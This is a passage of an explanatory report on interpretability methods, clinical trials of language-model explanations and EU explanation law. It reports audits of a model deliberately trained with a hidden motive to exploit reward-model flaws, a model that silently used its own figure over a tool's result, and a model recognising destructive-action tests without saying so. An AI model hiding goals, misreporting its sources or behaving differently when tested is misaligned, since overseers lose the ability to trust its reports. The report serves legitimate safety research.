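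Each graph also explains only one token. For a patient with a sudden severe headache, the model recommended asking about neck stiffness, and the graph covered only the word "neck". A full account of a 200-word answer would take a few hundred graphs, although an investigator could focus on the words that state the decision.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against using the method to rule out problems in a model. They write that finding no problem would be only "a very modest update" towards believing the model safe, because they might have missed one.

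### Models that describe another model's activations

Graphs require experts to interpret them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain questions about activations instead. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Software records an activation v from that model and adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

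h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Each list of numbers is treated as an arrow in space, and the bars stand for the arrow's length. The formula therefore keeps the direction of v and scales it to the length of h. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as which words came just before the recorded activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The best oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four such tests.

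One of the four tests included models that the researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after this training and described it. An auditing program then used the description to guess what had changed. The guesses scored about 2 out of 5 on average, much the same as with an existing method. A score of 2 means the program identified the subject of the training, and a higher score requires recognizing that something is wrong with the model. The researchers doubt that higher scores were possible, since most of the altered models behaved normally on other subjects. Even so, a hospital would learn from this result that someone had trained the model on medical material, but not that its advice had become dangerous.

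An oracle's answer is also generated text and has many of the weaknesses of a self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found answers that were too vague to disprove, and confidently made-up details when the researchers asked for more. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle works out the nearby text from the activation and answers from that, as anyone who had read the text could have done.

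Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced these problems with better training data, but their oracles still frequently invent details. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted a word only if at least eight answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items received an answer.

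### Describing activations without a question

An oracle's user must know what to ask, and the question may suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. They scored the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

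FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that figure, and an attribution graph supported this account. The answer was right, but a user would have believed it came from the tool. A security assistant that behaved the same way could search the logs and then report what it had expected to find.

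NLAs also invent details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 version's claims about the text were plausible 64% of the time for general themes, but only 24% for specific details. Its claims about the model's reasoning may be no more reliable, and they are harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself.

A good reconstruction score does not solve this problem. In the same study, researchers trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, starting from deliberately false descriptions. Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a version that started from sensible descriptions. Even in the sensible version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the training stage that rewards reconstruction. The experiment used one dated model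 and little training data, and Anthropic's NLAs did much better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods.

Used this way, NLAs can uncover things that other tools miss. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score responses during training. The auditor discovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% without the NLA, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts on a model that researchers had deliberately made misbehave.

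More recent work on Claude suggests a limit on what any model could report about itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarises the tool as finding the concepts that activations are "poised to verbalize" by measuring the activations' average effect on later output. The researchers argue that a privileged set of concepts is available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic and inaccessible. If they are right, even a model trained to be completely open would leave much of its calculation out of its explanations.

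### Who can apply these methods, and for how long do the findings hold?

Anyone who can query a model can estimate Shapley values by changing the input and recording the answers. The other methods require access to the model's internal activity, and normally to its weights. The makers of the leading commercial models keep these private, so a hospital that buys access to such a model must rely on its developer for this kind of evidence. Independent researchers face the same obstacle. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the co-authors employed by Anthropic ran all the Claude experiments.

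Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the results. A doctor could ask a model the preeclampsia question but could not suppress the preeclampsia features to see whether the answer changed. Open-weight models allow much more scrutiny. The Qwen experiment, which was possible because Anthropic had released its training code, exposed a weakness that a user of the finished tool might not have noticed.

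Expert time is another constraint. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, with more time needed for confirming experiments. At one hour per case, a service that makes 1,000 triage decisions a day would need 1,000 hours of expert work each day. NLAs require less expertise, but they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe, so running them on every token of a long record would take too much computation. A small decision tree needs none of this work, which is one argument for using simple models.

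Findings can also go out of date. An SAE or a replacement network is fitted to one set of weights, and an update changes those weights. Mesinovic and colleagues note that such changes already complicate the regulation of medical AI. The tools may still work after a small update, since Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on altered versions of a model without being retrained. Individual findings are less likely to hold, so investigators would have to repeat the experiment after an update to know whether pregnancy still counted for more than blood pressure.

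### Months to investigate, or minutes to decide

An assessor who has months before a system goes into use can work within these limits by choosing the cases, requiring access to the weights, and confirming a suspicion with more than one method. The most useful result may be finding a fault that the developer can correct. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a speaker of that language long before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for faulty training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

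Internal evidence can also help an assessor judge whether test results will carry over to real use. In tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the time NLA descriptions showed signs that it recognised the test, although it never mentioned this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. These percentages are better for comparing situations than for measuring how often the model recognised a test, but the large difference is a reason to make the tests more realistic.

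A doctor in an emergency department, or an analyst with a queue of alerts, can use very little of what these methods offer. An attribution graph would take too long to produce and would probably not explain the decision satisfactorily. Highlighting words is faster but can obscure how findings combine, and an NLA's description might contain invented details that the doctor has no time to check.

A probe is better suited to this work because it can run alongside the model and produce a warning within moments. If developers had enough examples of a particular error, they could train a probe to flag cases where the model's activity resembled its activity in those examples. The doctor could then check the flagged answers first, although the warning would not explain the model's decision.

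## Do explanations help clinicians and patients catch a model's errors?

A doctor with a waiting patient usually has only the explanation the model wrote. Ideally, it would make her more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. If it makes her more likely to accept either, it increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

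Researchers can test which of these happens by randomly assigning people to see a model's advice with or without an explanation. The results of the experiments published in 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while primary care physicians did best with no explanation. Medical students in one trial did not clearly benefit from correct explanations but did much worse with misleading ones.

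### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

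A control group of 24 worked without a language model. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in:

| Format of the advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Gain over no support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
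| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the one extra correct answer could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points, or less if some would have got that case right anyway. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format could raise their accuracy just by making them follow GPT-4's advice more often.

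Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the quality of the advice in two ways. They used a statistical model to adjust for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, and step-by-step reasoning was still associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. They also compared only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

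The percentages in that comparison would fit a set of just eight cases, which is too few to rule out a real benefit. GPT-4 was presumably right in nearly all of them, since the radiologists were, so the comparison reveals little about catching errors. The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 are more informative:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Bare diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step |
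|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed a model's wrong advice about as often when it included step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis, so the reasoning did not visibly help them catch errors. A list of five diagnoses did much more harm than the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

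These rates are rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases, depending on the format, and the wrong cases differed between formats. Some of the radiologists counted as following its wrong advice would also have made the same mistake without any advice.

When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, 94.0% of the readers shown step-by-step explanations still agreed with the diagnosis. Agreeing helped their accuracy, but it suggests that they were not using the reasoning to check the diagnosis. They may have recognised the disease from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

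### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with skin images. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title, but the detailed figures come from the 2025 preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the published version's two main results as "about 13%" and "about 21%", which agree with the preprint.

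In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They also saw the predictions of an image classifier, which was right about ten images and wrong about two. Some saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how their accuracy changed compared with their unaided judgement.

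| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language-model explanation had the largest effect in both directions. It also had the best overall result, because the classifier was right five times out of six:

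overall change = share right × gain − share wrong × loss = 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7

If the gain and loss stayed the same, people would do worse with the AI than without it once its accuracy fell below about 61%. The formula also treats all mistakes as equal, even though a person who dismisses a real melanoma may die of it, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary trip to the doctor.

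The wrong explanations usually described features that were in the picture. In one case, the classifier labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and a lay reader cannot know how much it should count in this case. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

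In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in each image, with 34 conditions in the pool. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction helped most and the language-model explanation least, but the interval for the 8.1-point difference between them ran from −20.7 to 4.4. Because that interval includes zero, the result shows only a tendency for physicians to do best without an explanation.

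Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since a physician can check the text against what she already knows. It may also be because the physicians started out wrong about nearly nine images in ten, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who switches from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis gets the same score.

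Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who seemed to defer to the AI more often than the physicians did. The researchers counted people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. This definition includes anyone who could not have diagnosed the other images even without the AI, so part of the difference may reflect knowledge rather than deference.

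The explanations did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy rose from near zero (0.084) without AI to 0.494 with language-model explanations. Doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can better decide when to ask a dermatologist.

GPT-4V received the image and a separate classifier's prediction and wrote reasons for that prediction, so its text could not show what had influenced the classifier. Xu and colleagues also note that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Their experiments therefore measure how people respond to a fluent argument for a prediction rather than to a model's account of its own decision.

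### The same advice with and without reasons

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to keep the advice the same. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student chose between five drugs for each of 15 patients, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Half of the students also read GPT-4o's medical reasoning.

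The explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Given how often the advice was right, the net gain was 3.3 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the study, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

Some students saw probabilities with the advice, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Wrong explanations did more damage in that format, 6.6 points compared with 3.1 for a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students uncertain and the explanation then swayed them towards the wrong drug.

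Knowledge did not reliably protect them either. Among the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, explanations added 3.6 points when the advice was right and subtracted 12.4 when it was wrong. These students had more correct judgements to lose, unlike the physicians in the skin disease experiment.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the model is very confident. That would help only if models were more accurate when they were more confident, but in tests by Mayne and colleagues, models' high-confidence answers were right no more often than their medium-confidence ones.

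A smaller trial used explanations that were deliberately false. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The students had not yet begun their main clinical training. A third of them received correct AI explanations, a third received plausible but misleading ones, and a third received none. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy...*, gives the results:

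| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading text promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when the explanations were correct, but their confidence did not differ between the two when the explanations were misleading.

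Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm these students more than correct ones help them. Misleading explanations raised the share of all answers that matched the promoted option from about 20% to 64%, while correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two percentage points. The size of this gap is puzzling, because correct explanations would probably have been more persuasive if they had pointed to an option as plainly as the misleading ones did. They may have been less direct, in which case the two sets differed in directness as well as accuracy.

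The questions were also very hard for these students. If each had five options, guessing would have yielded a score of about 20%, almost the same as that of the group without explanations. The result therefore applies to people with little knowledge of their own to check an explanation against. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) add in their editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, that the students worked without supervision, whereas trainees on a ward can discuss the AI's output with a senior doctor.

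Qualified doctors can also be misled. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions that one group received. Roughly 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The researchers changed the advice as a whole, so the trial does not show how much of the drop in scores came from the explanations.

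### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparison is between explained advice and bare advice, with right and wrong advice kept apart:

| Experiment | Readers | Effect of the explanation when the advice was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | +4.8 points | −6.5 points |
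| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | No clear benefit | Little change |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, step-by-step format | Followed it as often or more often | Followed it about as often |

Teng and colleagues' trial does not fit the table because no group received an answer without an explanation, so the harm they measured combines the effects of the wrong answer and the argument for it.

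A language model's explanation did not clearly make any of these four groups better at rejecting wrong advice than the bare answer did. The lay people and the students scored higher overall because they accepted right advice more often. An explanation can therefore look beneficial in a trial where the model is usually right and harmful in one where researchers have selected or invented more errors.

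The reader's ability to check the explanation also matters. A radiologist has the scan in front of her and years of practice reading scans. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be.

Some explanations make checking easier than others. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and its results favor explanations that readers can verify in the image itself. The task was a yes-or-no decision about one finding, which is much easier to check than a treatment plan based on a long medical record.

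Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

### Who should judge first?

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of the two judgements. Half the participants diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered their answer once the suggestion was hidden.

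The order changed final accuracy by only about half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither difference was significant. But Xu and colleagues report that seeing the suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. These extra errors had little effect on average accuracy because only about two of the 12 suggestions were wrong.

People also tended to defer more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although this increase was not significant after statistical adjustment. Among physicians, the increase was largest with language-model explanations, at 19.0 points. A physician seems less likely to notice a flaw in an explanation that has already shaped how she sees the image than in one she reads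 after making her own diagnosis.

Zewe reports that it may be better to make users commit to a diagnosis before the AI points out other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues cite an older trial that supports the opposite order. In that trial, suggestions improved general practitioners' diagnoses if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had minimal benefit afterwards. Both results make sense if early suggestions have more influence, whether they are right or wrong. The better order then depends on how often the model errs and how much harm its errors do.

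Committing to an answer before seeing advice does not fully protect people from wrong advice. In a study by Khanna and colleagues, students had to state how likely they thought each drug was to be right before they saw any advice, and explanations of wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Committing first also takes time, and a patient using a chatbot at home may have no diagnosis of her own to commit to.

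### Would a faithful explanation work better?

These trials varied the format of explanations, whether they were present, or whether they were medically correct, but not whether they faithfully described the model's reasoning. The radiologists' results therefore cannot show whether GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning described how it reached its diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. A medically correct explanation can still be unfaithful, because a chatbot that has copied a diagnosis from a hint can support it with sound medicine.

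*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing faithfulness. Its system, which is not a language model, recommends insulin doses and lists the ten factors that contributed most, using a variant of Shapley values that also credits pairs of factors. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

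Without telling the clinicians, the researchers replaced the explanations for another ten cases with false ones, made by shuffling the factors and their contributions. The system's benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. The effect was worst for the less experienced clinicians.

A shuffled explanation misreports what influenced the model, but it is also medically implausible. The researchers had experts check that none of the shuffled items matched a rare but plausible clinical situation, so the clinicians may have responded to the implausibility alone.

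The explanations that served as the good ones were not purely faithful either. He and colleagues adjusted them to fit medical knowledge by minimising a sum of two terms:

total error = mismatch with the model's output + penalty for breaking medical rules

A penalty of this kind makes an explanation more plausible, but normally makes it match the model less closely. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense, while the adjusted one showed it raising the dose. The model's recommendation had not changed, and if the model really had treated the combination wrongly, the adjustment would have hidden the fault from the doctor.

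To settle the matter, researchers would need explanations that differ in faithfulness but are equally plausible, with the model's answers held constant. Hint tests suggest how to produce them:

1. Add a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis to a set of patient records, and run the model many times with and without the letter.
2. Select equal numbers of cases where the letter changed the model's answer and cases where it made no difference, with right and wrong answers in both groups.
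3. Write two explanations for every case. One cites only clinical findings, and the other adds that the answer relied on the letter.
4. Randomly assign doctors to see the version that is true about the letter, the version that is false about it, or the bare answer.
5. Record how often the doctors accept right and wrong answers, how confident they are and how long they take.

Mentioning a referral letter might make doctors more careful, even if the letter had no influence on the model's answer. In this design, doctors would see the sentence about the letter equally often whether they read true or false explanations. If those who read true explanations rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, the benefit would have to come from the sentence being true. Independent doctors would also have to confirm beforehand that both versions were equally clear and medically plausible.

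The trial would establish only the value of disclosing one known influence, and it would have to be large. Each group would need about 290 judgements of wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in how often doctors accept them. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, 23 radiologists each judged four wrong answers shown with step-by-step reasoning, a total of 92 judgements.

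## What explanations do European law and the US medical regulator require?

Experiments have not clearly shown that a language model's explanation helps doctors reject its wrong advice, but several rules already require explanations or favour developers who supply them. A company that sells a language model to hospitals in the European Union and the United States has to consider at least five:

| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What |
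|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The developer | The organisation that uses the system | How well the system performs and how to interpret its output |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer, mainly through the system's design | The staff who oversee it | What they need in order to understand, question and override it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
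| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The person affected by an automated decision | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | The developer | The health professional | The basis for a recommendation |

None of these rules mentions faithfulness. Whether a rule requires a faithful account of a single decision depends on its wording and the systems it covers.

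### How medical software becomes high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Most AI medical devices are high-risk under this second rule because EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

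Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties still apply alongside the product law. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where the product law largely replaces those duties. It also required the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already protects people equally well, so that particular duties can be limited. The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14, among others, so the explanation requirements for medical devices could shrink before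 they take effect.

### Information for the hospital and its staff

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This wording does not require developers to build a system that can explain every answer.

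The instructions must also be correct. If a developer told hospitals that the reasons its model writes show how the model reached each answer, that statement would be hard to defend, because models in the hint tests often left out what had changed their answers. The developer could more safely describe the text as an argument for the answer that may omit what influenced it.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. A doctor can do most of this without a faithful account of how the model reached a particular answer, since she can reject a drug without knowing why the model suggested it.

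Correct interpretation is harder. Suppose a colleague's note in a patient's record suggests pneumonia, and the model gives the same diagnosis because of the note but cites only the symptoms. The doctor may then mistake the model's diagnosis for an independent second opinion. This is a good reason to read Articles 13 and 14 as requiring disclosure of such influences. But the wording does not clearly require it, and the technical standards that might settle the question are late.

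A regulator can demand more than a hospital can. The European Union also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order companies to give it access to their AI systems and provide related explanations. This power applies mainly where the same company or group of companies developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own supervisors. With enough access, the AI Office's experts could run hint tests or examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its self-explanations.

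### Who can demand an explanation under Article 86?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the amended text, the right applies only if an organisation based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

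A medical device that is high-risk only under Annex I therefore falls outside Article 86. If software that reads scans misses a patient's tumour, she has no right to an explanation under this article, while a job applicant rejected with the help of AI may have one. Emergency triage systems are an exception because Annex III lists them. Some of these systems are also medical devices. The Omnibus requires systems in both categories to follow the assessment procedure in device law but does not remove them from Annex III, so a patient could still rely on Article 86.

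Article 86 requires the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". If a triage nurse weighed the software's advice against her own examination, the hospital could describe her reasons. But if she accepted the category the software assigned, that category was the main element of her decision, and a useful explanation would have to include why the software assigned it. The article does not specify whether the hospital must explain this.

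*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If that is their purpose, an unfaithful explanation defeats it by leading people to contest the wrong point.

It is also unclear when people can use the right. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Omnibus did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But under an amended transitional rule, the Act applies to Annex III systems on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, when the postponed duties begin, only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Organisations may therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind them yet, although systems intended for public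 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

How long systems built on language models stay exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change in design. Developers update their models often, so if replacing the model inside a triage system counts, most systems will soon lose the exemption. If it does not, a privately run hospital could keep using an exempt system for years.

### Aviation and cybersecurity

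The AI Act lists civil aviation in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 are not among them. Article 108 instead amends the EU's civil aviation regulation so that the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components.

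The Omnibus extended this duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers in aviation. It amended seven articles, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary that quotes the changes. The right in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so these amendments do not extend it to aviation law. Aviation authorities decide in detail what a system must explain.

Security assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk rules for another reason. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but under recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. So a language model that reads security alerts for a water company would not normally be high-risk on this ground. Even if it were, Article 86 would not apply, because it excludes critical infrastructure.

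A recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, includes the new definition of a safety component, which still covers any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. If a security tool could shut down a water company's pumps without human approval, a regulator might argue that it was more than a cybersecurity component.

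### The customer who could not get a phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, provides an older right to an explanation. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The right mainly concerns decisions covered by Article 22, which are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

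The leading case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a customer in Austria could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic behind it. A court in Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

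In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the Court ruled that handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access.

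The words "actually applied" come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the AI Act. If a lender's formula depended on a customer's postcode, an explanation that cited only income would not describe the principles actually applied, even if it sounded reasonable. The right also concerns the individual case. The datenschutz notizen article *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court's reference to using a person's data "with a view to obtaining a specific result, such as a credit profile".

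A company with a conventional scoring formula can look up how much each item contributed to the score, but a company that uses a language model has no such formula. It could truthfully report that the model read the application and generated an assessment, but the customer would learn almost nothing from that. It could instead pass on the model's own explanation, which would be more informative but possibly false.

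The Court also suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Software can test such a counterfactual on the model itself, as Randl and colleagues did. Counterfactuals are therefore the most promising way to meet the Court's standard with a language model, although they may leave out other influences on the decision.

Most clinical decisions would probably not qualify as automated, since a doctor makes the final choice. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If doctors routinely approved a model's suggestions without examining them, a patient might be able to argue that those suggestions were automated decisions too.

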